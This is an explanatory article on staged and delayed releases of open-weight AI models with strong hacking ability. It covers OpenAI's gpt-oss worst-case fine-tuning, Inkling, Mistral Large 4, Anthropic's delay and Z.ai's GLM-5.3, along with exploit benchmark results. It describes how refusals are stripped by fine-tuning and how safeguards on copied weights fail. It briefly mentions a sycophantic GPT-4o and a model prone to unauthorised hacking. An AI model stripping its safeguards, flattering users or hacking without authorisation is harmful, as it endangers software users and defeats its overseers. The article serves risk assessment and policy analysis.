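# Delaying and Auditing Open-Weight AI Models with Claimed Cyber Capabilities

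## Open weights, staged release and claims about hacking ability

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights the public can download. The weights are numbers set during training, often hundreds of billions of them, and together with the model's code and configuration they determine how it responds. Someone with a copy can run the model on hardware they own or rent, which is known as self-hosting. With hosted access, the model runs on an operator's servers and users send it requests over the internet, so the operator can monitor, restrict or end the service.

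Some developers now announce a model that is strong at programming or at finding software flaws, offer it first as a hosted service, and publish the weights days or weeks later. When the developer says it is holding the weights back for safety, the interval is a safety delay. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and published the weights on 28 August.

The argument for delaying a release usually starts from a cyber-capability claim. This is a developer's statement, most often a benchmark score, of how well a model finds or exploits software vulnerabilities (flaws that let an attacker do something the software should prevent). To judge the delay, a reader needs to know what control the developer gives up when it publishes the weights and what the score measured.

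### What a download contains

A release of open weights is a folder of files, usually on a public hosting site such as Hugging Face. The weights take up almost all of the space. A small configuration file records the architecture, including the number of layers, their width and the maximum input length, which a computer needs to assemble the weights into a working network. The tokenizer cuts text into the units that the model reads (tokens) and turns the model's output back into text. The chat template is a short piece of code that joins the instructions, the user's messages and the model's earlier replies into one stream of text, with the separators that the model saw in training. A licence states what the downloader may do with the files.

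A model with intact weights can still answer badly or ignore its instructions if a small file such as the chat template is wrong. Many users run a quantized copy instead of the original weights. This copy stores the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory and may behave differently as a result. Serving artifacts are everything besides the original weights that affects how a running model behaves, namely the tokenizer, chat template, quantized copies, inference software and settings.

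De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, takes the term "open source" from the Open Source Initiative and applies it only to models released with their training data and code as well as their weights. Most open-weight models do not qualify because their datasets or training methods are proprietary.

Inkling is a typical case. Thinking Machines, an American company, released it in July 2026 as its first foundation model, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). The licence is Apache 2.0, a permissive licence common in open-source software. The software developer Simon Willison quotes the company's description of the training data, which gives little detail beyond mentioning public internet content and some third-party datasets. A downloader can therefore run and alter Inkling, but cannot retrain it from scratch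 or check whether the training data contained the problems on which the model later scored well.

### The stages of access

Staged release means moving a model in steps through the intermediate levels of access between fully closed to outsiders and open weights that anyone can copy. Thinking Machines described its version in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, after publishing Inkling.

At the narrowest stage of release, the developer lets only vetted organisations, such as those that defend widely used software, query the model on the developer's own servers. The developer can then log who asked for what, change the model or its filters quickly, and close any account. Anthropic worked this way in Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of trusted organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that by Anthropic's account had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities.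 Thinking Machines compares the arrangement to responsible disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the vendor privately so that a patch can be released before the flaw becomes public. The comparison is only partly right, because a disclosed flaw has one vendor, who may be able to fix it with one patch, whereas a capable model may find flaws in software whose maintainers were not given access.

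The company would also give vetted safety researchers white-box access, which lets them inspect the model's internals. Researchers learned much of what they know about the weakness of refusals by studying open weights directly. The developer keeps more control in such an arrangement if the weights stay on its machines.

The next stage is a monitored public service. The developer now has far more users and knows less about each of them, but it has almost as much technical control as before. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists the controls that hosting allows: identity checks on customers, monitoring for misuse, filters on inputs and outputs, and enforcement of usage rules. Hosting also lets the developer withdraw a version. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, then went back to an earlier version after outside evaluation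 found the new one excessively sycophantic and prone to encouraging self-harm. During a monitored period, the developer learns what people try to do with the model, but learns less about what they could do without the filters.

Hosted fine-tuning lets customers train a finished model further on new examples while the provider keeps the weights. A service such as Thinking Machines' Tinker lets them use their own data, loss functions (the formulas that score the model's errors during training) and training loops. Because customers can change the model's behaviour as well as prompt it, the worst possible misuse is worse than with a plain chat service. The provider can still watch usage, keep guardrails in place and revoke access. Fine-tuning also helps defenders. The team that won the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA, fine-tuned a model to find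 and fix vulnerabilities.

It is not obvious how strict the guardrails should be at this stage. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer that uses hosted fine-tuning to rehearse an open release will typically not want to restrict the training data, because it wants to see realistic misuse. They add that malicious users would then have little reason to disguise their activity. That second point seems optimistic if the developer has already announced a release date, because an attacker who expects the weights in two weeks can wait for them and leave no record.

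In the last stage, users download the model. The developer can count downloads from the official page and read what people choose to publish about their work, but it can no longer see how anyone uses the model. It can issue a corrected version, but users may ignore it. Deleting the files from the hosting site makes the model harder to find but doesn't remove the copies people already have. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million monthly downloads when Casper and colleagues wrote, and they knew of no reliable way to stop people from using or sharing existing copies of such a model.

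Copied weights do not reliably keep their safeguards. Anyone who controls the machine can easily switch off filters that run beside the model, and De Gregorio notes that rate limits, access controls and watermarking fail for the same reason. Refusals trained into the model last slightly longer. Researchers have tried to build models that resist hostile fine-tuning, but by Casper and colleagues' reading of the literature, the best methods held for only several hundred training steps in independent tests. An attacker might overcome even resistance to thousands of steps in minutes, for tens of dollars. Publishing a model's weights therefore also releases, in effect, every version of the model that others can make from them on a modest budget.

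Developers can also lose control of a model's weights before they plan to release them, so a safety delay lasts only as long as they can keep the weights secure. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model before releasing the weights. Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted launch.

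Thinking Machines says access should widen only when evidence about the model and the readiness of defenders supports it, rather than in a fixed sequence that ends with open weights. It adds that a model that stays closed today may become safe enough to open later. The company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It leaves to a later, more detailed framework what evidence should move a stronger model from one stage to the next and what should halt it. These criteria are hard to set, and without them almost any schedule could be called a "staged release".

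### GPT-2, the first staged release

The term "staged release" dates from 2019, when it was applied to a much weaker model. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. OpenAI released a far smaller version with sampling code but withheld the dataset, the training code and the full model's weights. It feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abusive posts, spam and phishing. The company called the decision an experiment, said it wasn't sure it was right, and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work.

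Many academics objected. Jeremy Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, reported within days that the reaction among language researchers was largely negative: some thought the model nothing special, and some saw no motive for withholding it other than publicity. In May OpenAI moved from withholding to what it called staged release, and shared the larger versions with selected partners. Solaiman and colleagues' *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) gives the rationale, which was to leave time between releases for analysing risks and benefits as the models grew. The four sizes came out in February (124 million parameters), May (355 million), August (774 million) and November (1.5 billion). (OpenAI's early posts give slightly lower counts for the first three.)

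In August OpenAI said that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, could still change its intention to publish the largest one. Neither changed the plan. OpenAI's findings in November were mixed. Readers surveyed by Cornell University gave the largest model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down and 6.07 for the one below that. OpenAI took the small gain between the top two sizes as a reason to release the largest. Partners at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95 per cent of the largest model's text, which the company considered too low for the detector to be used alone. The company had seen "no strong evidence" of misuse so far.

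That last finding is equally consistent with a delay that gave society time to prepare and with a model that was never very dangerous. OpenAI had no usage logs because it ran no public service for GPT-2, and it conceded that it could not be aware of all threats. Other groups had also released larger language models by November.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages by publishing a series of different models, weakest first, and each publication was final for that size. In 2026, developers usually stage a release by gradually giving more people access to a single model. The older method let the public study real weights while the strongest model stayed closed, but a small model is an imperfect guide to what a larger one can do. The newer method tests the model that will be released, but under controls that end on release.

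### What the cyber tests measure

GPT-2's developers worried about persuasive text, and surveying readers was a reasonable way to test for it. Hacking involves a longer series of tasks, and different benchmarks test different parts of it. In all of these benchmarks, the model acts as an agent, which means it takes many steps using tools such as a command line. The software, tools and budgets around the model are called the harness.

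*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an agent can reproduce known vulnerabilities, using 1,507 historical flaws from 188 software projects. Developers of the Claude, Kimi and GLM models have all reported results on it. In the main task, the agent receives a program's source code from before the flaw was fixed, with a short description of the flaw. It must write a proof of concept, which is an input that triggers the flaw. The graders run that input on the program before and after the fix, using builds with sanitizers (runtime checks that halt a program when it mishandles memory). The agent passes if the old version crashes and the fixed one does not.

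In CyberGym's main task, somebody has already found the flaw and told the agent roughly where to look, so it is imprecise to describe the task as finding vulnerabilities, as people often do. The benchmark has four levels of help, and a score is hard to interpret without its level. Only level 0, which withholds the description of the flaw, resembles open-ended discovery. Level 3 also provides the patch, which imitates the patch gap, the time between a fix becoming available and its installation on affected machines, when attackers can study the fix to learn about the flaw.

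Reproduction and discovery do overlap. The team's agents found 34 new vulnerabilities, some by accident while attempting the set tasks. But the benchmark score doesn't count these, and it covers only memory errors, mostly in C and C++ programs. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), a successor with 920 vulnerabilities, measures more of the process, including discovery, proof of concept and repair.

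Crashing a program is much easier than exploiting the flaw that caused the crash. An exploit is an input or program that uses the flaw to do something the attacker wants, such as running their own code on the victim's machine. Triggering a flaw mostly involves reading source code and working out which input reaches the faulty line. To write an exploit, an attacker must also reason precisely about the program's memory as it runs and get past defences designed to stop exploits.

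*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) starts where CyberGym stops, giving the agent an input that already triggers the flaw and requiring a working exploit. To succeed, the agent must retrieve a secret that can be reached only through unauthorised code execution. A second AI agent then checks that it did not exploit an easier flaw instead. The 898 tasks come from ordinary programs, V8 (the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser) and the Linux kernel. With standard defences off, safeguards disabled and two hours per task, Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120, and GLM-5.1, an earlier model in Z.ai's series, solved 4. Success rates fell substantially with the defences on, though not to zero.

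*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measures how far models get in exploiting 41 known flaws in V8, dividing exploitation into 16 capabilities on five tiers. An agent must reach the faulty code, trigger the flaw, gain limited control of memory inside V8's protective sandbox, extend that control beyond the sandbox, and finally run its own code. Automatic checks verify every step, so an agent cannot pass by claiming success. The eight publicly available models routinely reached the faulty code and caused crashes. Only one of them, GPT-5.5, ran its own code, on a single flaw and only with OpenAI's command-line tool as the harness. Mythos Preview, which was not public, did so on 18 of the 41 flaws. A test that only checked for crashes would have shown much smaller differences between the nine models.

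Two exploit benchmarks on the same software can give different results. Mythos Preview solved 38 of ExploitGym's 185 V8 tasks, about 21 per cent, with defences off. On ExploitBench it succeeded on 44 per cent with every defence on, which should be harder. ExploitBench supplies the patch that fixed each flaw, while ExploitGym withholds it by default. The benchmarks also set different budgets (300 turns versus two hours) and chose their flaws differently. Readers cannot tell from the published totals how much each difference contributed to the gap.

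A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines in which an agent has to get from a starting point to a distant goal. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, built one called The Last Ones, with 32 steps that it estimates would take a human about 20 hours. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the range includes reconnaissance, credential theft and movement between machines, and the goal is to obtain the contents of a protected database. Benchmarks that test single flaws leave out much of this.

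Length alone also makes a range hard. If an agent gets each step right with independent probability *p*, and any failure ends the attempt, it completes all 32 steps with probability *p*³². That is about 72 per cent at 99 per cent reliability per step, and about 19 per cent at 95. Real agents can retry and real steps vary in difficulty, so the formula is only a rough guide, but test results show a similar pattern. Mythos Preview, the first model to finish The Last Ones, did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. In separate tests by the same institute, it solved 73 per cent of expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, which are self-contained hacking puzzles, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. GPT-5.5 later finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts and failed to complete a second range that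 simulates an industrial control system, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

The models' ranking is more consistent across tests than their scores are. Mythos Preview outperformed GPT-5.5 on both exploit benchmarks and on The Last Ones. A high CyberGym score is therefore some reason to suspect that a model will exploit flaws and cross networks better than competing models, but it is weak evidence that the model can do either reliably.

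Completing a range does not show that a model could break into a well-run company. The institute's ranges have no active defenders or defensive tooling, and it considers them easier targets than real networks, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. The institute interpreted the Mythos result as applying to small, weakly defended systems that the attacker can already access. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) adds some of the missing difficulty, with eight ranges containing 156 internal machines and some tests that put the agents under defensive pressure. The agents often overlooked ways in, gave different results between runs, and set off honeypots, which are decoy machines used to detect intruders.

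## Deciding whether to hold the weights back

Before deciding whether to publish weights, a developer has to estimate what the model could do once someone has removed its safeguards and trained it further, because benchmark scores only measure the model as the developer built it. It then has to compare that estimate with the models people can already download, and judge whether defenders are ready. If it decides to wait, it has to set a length for the delay and a condition for ending it. Developers have documented their measurements of capability much better than their judgements about defenders' readiness and when to end a delay.

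### OpenAI's two postponements

OpenAI went through most of these steps in 2025 with gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. It postponed the release twice. In June Sam Altman, the chief executive, said the model would miss its planned date because of "something unexpected and quite amazing", according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’* (2025). In July, with the launch due the following week, he postponed it again without naming a new date. He said the team needed to run more safety tests and review "high-risk areas", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). Aidan Clark, a senior researcher at the company, added that OpenAI could not retire this model as it retires hosted ones.

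Only the second postponement was for safety reasons. OpenAI published the weights a little over three weeks later, on 5 August, as Goldman reported in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (2025).

### Worst-case fine-tuning

OpenAI's main test was worst-case fine-tuning, in which a developer trains its own model to comply with harmful requests, or to get better at harmful tasks, and measures how dangerous it becomes. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Developers of earlier open models had reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, which reveals little about a model that attackers can retrain. The OpenAI team imagined an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good training infrastructure and a seven-figure dollar computing budget, who could improve gpt-oss but could not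 build an equally capable model from scratch.

The team trained gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that meet a goal. One round rewarded compliance with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. This changed little for hacking, since the original model had never refused any of the cyber tests. The team also trained a version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges from school, university and uncategorised sets, giving it a command line with standard attack tools and a web browser. The team blocked websites that held the solutions. It reserved a set of professional-level challenges and five small cyber ranges for the final test.

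The extra training barely helped. The score on the professional challenges rose slightly, by less than the margin of error, and stayed below that of o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports a difference of three percentage points, on a measure that counts a challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds. No model completed a range without help. Wallace and colleagues imply that some attempts succeeded when the models received a rough plan of attack, but OpenAI reports in the model card that none did.

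Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the failures to the model's general weaknesses as an agent. It misjudged time limits, mishandled its tools and abandoned promising approaches. Other ways of getting more ability out of the model, such as training it on a stronger model's solutions or picking the best of several proposed steps, added at most four percentage points.

The team also estimated that reaching 75 per cent on the professional challenges would take about 367 attempts at each. That many attempts might well expose an intruder on a live network, but an attacker who searches downloaded source code for flaws can retry undetected as often as the budget allows. For that kind of work, a score based on 12 attempts understates the risk.

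A determined attacker might also have done better than OpenAI's team, which used a basic harness and had no real-world zero-days (flaws unknown to the vendor) in its training data. The result may not hold for later models. If gpt-oss gained little because it handled long tasks poorly, a model that handles them well might gain more from the same training. Developers of stronger models need to repeat the test instead of relying on OpenAI's finding.

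OpenAI gave different arguments for releasing gpt-oss in its two main areas of risk. In biology, it compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models. In cybersecurity, it compared gpt-oss only with o3, so the study does not show how much the release added to the hacking ability of downloadable models. OpenAI argued instead that the retrained model scored below o3, which it had judged to be well below "High". In its Preparedness Framework, a model reaches "High" when it significantly increases existing routes to severe harm.

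The biology comparison changed during OpenAI's assessment. DeepSeek R1-0528 was the main rival at first, and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, found that the retrained gpt-oss generally did better than that model. Then Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, and OpenAI found in follow-up tests that they were competitive with the retrained gpt-oss. Releasing gpt-oss might have advanced open models in biology at the start of the assessment but no longer did so by the end, even though gpt-oss itself was no safer.

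### What the outside reviewers could judge

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to review the fine-tuning method. The reviewers saw an early draft of the study, details of the training data and results from fine-tuning another model, o4-mini, the same way. They also had an hour to question the team. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI says it acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they marked as highly urgent. One recommendation it declined was to rerun every test with a stronger harness, because it expected little extra gain.

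METR (2025) made 17 of the 22 recommendations and disclosed the limits of its role. OpenAI would consider only proposals that it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its published account. METR removed a reference to a confidential draft at OpenAI's request, though it says its conclusions did not change. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

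METR also asked OpenAI for clear criteria for classifying a model as "High". OpenAI answered that it decides holistically, from test results, threat models, safeguards and other evidence. It later said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not share them. METR counted the request as only partly met. Without the thresholds, outsiders can judge whether OpenAI tried hard enough to make the model dangerous, but not how close the result came to stopping the release.

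### Inkling's assessment

Thinking Machines took a similar approach with Inkling and a smaller version, Inkling-Small. Its internal tests covered offensive hacking, knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and general misuse, including tasks in which the model acts as an agent. Another set of tests paired harmful prompts with harmless look-alikes in text, images and audio, across 17 languages. The results were similar to those of other open-weight models.

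Four outside organisations had early access to the model. Scale AI looked for breaches of Thinking Machines' rules for the model, Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. Only FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous hacking ability, along with weapons knowledge. Thinking Machines says the testers found no abilities that would meaningfully raise real-world risk beyond that of existing open-weight models, and that those who examined safeguards did not find them meaningfully weaker than those of existing models.

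Thinking Machines then fine-tuned variants of both models to comply with harmful requests and ran the hacking and weapons tests on them. These variants also remained comparable to existing open-weight models. The test was less demanding than OpenAI's because the training it describes removed refusals without trying to improve hacking skill. The results are therefore a reasonable guide to what a casual misuser could do with Inkling, but less so for a well-funded team. The company's account gives no scores, so readers cannot tell how large a difference "comparable" might cover.

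Thinking Machines decided to release Inkling mainly because people could already download models that were at least as strong in these areas, and defenders were already dealing with them. It called such a finding important but not sufficient. It also considered whether harmful abilities would be easier to use because Inkling handles images and sound, or because it is easy to customise and obtain.

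### Marginal risk and its limits

Both companies appealed to marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools make possible. If *R*(*S*) is the expected harm when people can download the set of models *S*, the marginal risk of a new model *m* is *R*(*S* with *m*) − *R*(*S*). When *S* already contains a model as capable, as cheap to run and as easy to modify as *m*, this difference is close to zero, even if *R*(*S*) is large. Withholding *m* would then prevent almost no harm and deprive people of a useful model. This reasoning is hard to fault when applied to a single decision.

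Small gains can add up when developers apply this test repeatedly. Suppose they treat a gain of three percentage points on an exploit benchmark as negligible, and the best open model solves 20 per cent of the tasks. After ten such gains, the best open model solves 50 per cent, yet every release has passed the test because each one raised the baseline for the next. Developers might not even detect a single gain, since some of the confidence intervals in OpenAI's study were several percentage points wide. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could take open models to a dangerous level without any clear jump, and they advise developers to consider absolute risk as well.

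A developer can guard against this drift by comparing its model with a fixed list, such as the models available a year earlier, or by setting a ceiling that no comparison can override. Either rule would sometimes require it to hold back a model when a rival's equivalent is already public, which achieves little unless the rival follows the same rule. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, calls for shared standards partly for this reason. It describes OpenAI's comparison for gpt-oss as a moving target, and notes that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. It also says OpenAI decided without external oversight, which is fair, although outsiders did review the testing.

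The choice of baseline models also matters. OpenAI used o3, a hosted model, partly as a stand-in for what attackers could achieve by tricking closed models into helping them. But because nobody can recall published weights, an open model that is no more dangerous than a hosted one may still add a lot of risk over the following years. Models with equal scores can also differ in risk, for instance if one is cheaper to run or easier to fine-tune.

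### How long to wait, and for what

Thinking Machines considers defenders' readiness separately from the model's ability. It uses "readiness" to mean layers of defence, such as organisations that can patch early or catch attacks in progress, and researchers with AI tools for strengthening defences. It has not yet settled how to measure readiness. A developer could start by checking whether the maintainers of widely used software have had access to the model, how many serious flaws they have found with it, and how many of those they have fixed.

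To see what different delays can achieve, suppose a developer has a model that is clearly better at exploiting software than any model people can download. The developer expects a rival to publish a comparable open model in four months, or about 17 weeks. That gap is plausible, because the leading Chinese and American open-weight models were about three months apart in December 2026 on the measure used in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Suppose also that defenders with hosted access need ten weeks to find the worst flaws in important software, fix them and get the fixes installed.

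In two weeks, those defenders can scan the most important code and begin reporting what they find. The developer can correct mistakes in its files and see how people try to misuse the service. But it then publishes the weights eight weeks before the fixes are in place, and attackers get this level of ability 15 weeks earlier than they would have from the rival.

A six-month delay covers all ten weeks of repair work and leaves another seven weeks for software that takes longer to fix. The rival publishes its model at that point, so no delay in this example can give defenders more than four months. For the last two months, the developer is withholding an ability that attackers can download elsewhere, which adds little security.

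Waiting also hurts defenders. A hospital or defence contractor that may not send its source code to someone else's servers cannot use the hosted model. It loses two weeks under the short delay and four months under the long one, after which it can turn to the rival's model. Other security teams can use the hosted service, but its filters may block legitimate work, because a defender who wants to prove that a flaw is serious asks for much the same thing as an attacker.

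The developer does not know when the rival will publish. If two, four and six months are equally likely, a six-month delay keeps this level of ability from the public for four months on average. The first two months of the delay are certain to be useful, the third and fourth have a two-thirds chance of being useful, and the fifth and sixth have a one-third chance. An extra day of delay is useful only if no comparable model is out yet, so its value falls as that becomes less likely.

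The rival's model would also serve defenders who need to host their own, so the risk of its early arrival does not by itself settle how long to wait. The repair work matters more, because once users have installed the main fixes, each further week of delay prevents less harm but still keeps the model from those defenders. On these assumptions, the best time to publish is probably soon after the tenth week, much later than the short delay allows and much earlier than the long one.

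The developer would therefore do better to tie the end of the delay to the repair work than to choose a round number of weeks. It could promise to publish once the maintainers of a named list of projects have released fixes for the serious flaws found so far, and to review the decision on a set date if they have not. It might also end the delay if a comparable open model appears. This condition is sensible for one developer but risky as a general practice, because the least patient developer would then set the date for everyone. If two developers each expected the other to publish soon, both might publish earlier than they otherwise would.

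### Gaps with other causes

A developer may release a model's weights later than its hosted version for reasons other than safety. Mistral, a French developer, opened Large 4 as a hosted preview on 6 October 2026 and promised the weights by the end of the month, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models* gave the promised date as 27 October. The weights appeared on 29 October.

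Mistral gave a safety reason for at least part of the wait. Cybernews reported that cybersecurity experts and government authorities would test the capabilities of a less restricted version before the public release. But the company also kept developing the model. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that three weeks of extra training raised the model's coding and cyber-defence scores. Mistral said in CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users* that tests with governments and corporate users had helped improve its performance.

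These two uses of the time can conflict. If the developer trains the model further after outsiders test a preview, their results describe an earlier version of what it publishes. A model that gets better at finding flaws to fix can also help people who want to exploit them, so a rise in cyber-defence scores is a reason to test again. Mistral concedes that Large 4 could make real attacks easier and says it adjusted the safeguards accordingly. By Mistral's own measurement, the model refuses 96.6 per cent of malicious cyber requests, but users who download the weights can train it to stop refusing. Mistral had announced a release date, and the press reported no test result that would have led it to keep the weights back.

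Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, according to Raschka. The date alone does not show whether or why the company held them back first.

Amazon announced Ergo on 1 December and released it for download at the same time as on Bedrock, its hosted service, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*. Ron Diamant, a vice president in Amazon's chips division, said the company had seen a market opening for an open-weight model from an American company of its reputation, as quoted in Khaleej Times' *Amazon joins frontier AI race with surprise launch* (2026).

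A developer can finish its safety tests before it announces a model, so releasing the weights on the same day is not evidence of carelessness. Amazon did, however, give up the chance to learn from monitored public use first. An argument that releasing Ergo added little marginal risk would depend on the test used to compare it with other models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which people could already download, scored higher on the general index that Raschka used, while Ergo scored higher on Amazon's own software-engineering test, but neither test measures hacking ability.

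Developers also have commercial reasons for a hosted-only period. Until the weights are public, customers have to use the model through the developer or a partner. Afterwards, other companies may be able to host it and compete on price. The developer also collects feedback during this period, and Mistral thanked its early customers for theirs when it published the weights. But Mistral had less need to protect its hosting income this way, because its terms require anyone who offers Large 4 as a service to others to obtain a separate commercial licence, according to news.at.

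A developer can benefit commercially from a delay and still have a real safety reason for it. To judge the safety reason, outsiders can look at what the developer tested during the delay, whether it published the results, and whether it left itself free to wait longer. By these criteria, OpenAI's July postponement is the clearest safety delay among these cases. OpenAI published a detailed study of the risks, named no end date, and was not selling hosted access to gpt-oss in the meantime.

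### Delaying a closed model

Anthropic delayed the release of a closed model in late 2026. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would spend six more weeks strengthening safeguards before releasing its latest model (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Without them, he said, the model was more likely to help malicious users or to take unauthorised actions such as hacking. The company's misuse classifiers, programs that detect harmful requests, were not yet good enough. Anthropic also limited its own employees' use of the model, and Amodei said he might extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

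Amodei also hoped the pause would push other leading companies to call for a larger halt. But the company gave outside evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, "employee-like access" to its models, much more than METR had when it reviewed the gpt-oss study.

Unlike a developer of open weights, Anthropic can still tighten the classifiers or withdraw the model after launch. This can stop later attacks, though it can't undo one that has already succeeded. Developers of open weights would also get less from six weeks of work on classifiers and monitoring, because neither restricts people who self-host the model. Their time is better spent on worst-case tests and on helping defenders repair software, since fixes that users install before the weights are public will still protect them afterward.

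## GLM-5.3: two weeks from announcement to download

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks, and it published them on the fourteenth day. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, considers this the first time a Chinese lab publicly gave safety as its reason for delaying weights. Other Chinese labs may have waited for the same reason without saying so. Z.ai published detailed figures on the model's hacking ability but very little about what it did during the delay.

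### From 14 to 28 August

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on Friday 14 August 2026. It warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would spend two weeks testing and strengthening its controls before release, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

Hosted access began the same day for some users. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, a newsletter article published that day, describes the model as available only through Z.ai's coding subscription, with the API (the interface other software uses to send requests) to follow soon. Kylon's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 for coding and cyber defense* also lists ZCode, Z.ai's programming product, and reports that Z.ai would open the API and the weights in stages after further safety evaluations. My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*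 lists the API among the channels open at launch, but the other two accounts agree that it was not yet open and are more specific.

On 18 August the Italian technology firm noze checked Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese hosting site, and found the weights on neither (noze, *GLM-5.3*). Z.ai announced the release date in late August and published the weights on both sites on 28 August.

*GLM-5.3* (2026), Hugging Face's machine-readable record of the repository, shows that Z.ai created it on 25 August, three days before the release, and last changed it on 4 September, a week after the release. Neither date establishes when people could first download the weights, because a developer can fill a private repository before opening it to the public and edit it afterward. IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell’AI* (2026) also reported that Z.ai had kept its promise.

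### "Faster than we expected"

Z.ai explains its concern briefly in *GLM-5.3*, the model card that accompanies the weights, writing that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" as it scaled up post-training. Post-training teaches a model that has already learned from a large body of text to follow instructions and complete tasks. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes every gain to post-training. The company gave the model longer and more varied tasks to practise on, according to CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*.

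Axios reported that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. Z.ai calls the cyber ability "emergent", which could suggest that nobody trained for it. The two accounts are compatible if Z.ai wanted the model to improve at hacking and was surprised by how much it did. In that case, Z.ai could have foreseen the need for safety tests and planned them before the training ended.

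Z.ai's explanation also affects how much a delay could achieve. Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights on 16 June, according to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026). If further training accounts for the whole difference between the two models, a group with those weights, suitable practice tasks and enough computing power could have started on similar improvements in June. Few attackers have these resources, though a state might.

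The result also differs from OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss, which barely improved at hacking after extra training. GLM-5.3 is evidence that a model better at long tasks can improve at hacking much more. The comparison is imperfect because Z.ai improved the model's general programming at the same time and may have spent far more than the seven-figure budget OpenAI assumed for an attacker. The model card doesn't include the amount of computing power used, and Z.ai reports no worst-case fine-tuning test.

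### Z.ai's scores

Z.ai ran three cyber benchmarks itself. The table gives its results for both GLM models and the figures it lists for two closed American models.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (known flaws reproduced) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench (average share of exploitation steps achieved) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
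| ExploitGym (tasks solved, two-hour budget) | 29 | 105 | 181 | 216 |
| ExploitGym (tasks solved, six-hour budget) | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

GLM-5.3 gained about seven percentage points on CyberGym, more than doubled its ExploitBench score, and solved more than three times as many ExploitGym tasks. Much of the launch coverage led with CyberGym, where GLM-5.3 came first, but that test alone would show only a modest improvement on a model that people could already download. The case for a delay depends much more on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which measure whether a model can turn a flaw into an attack.

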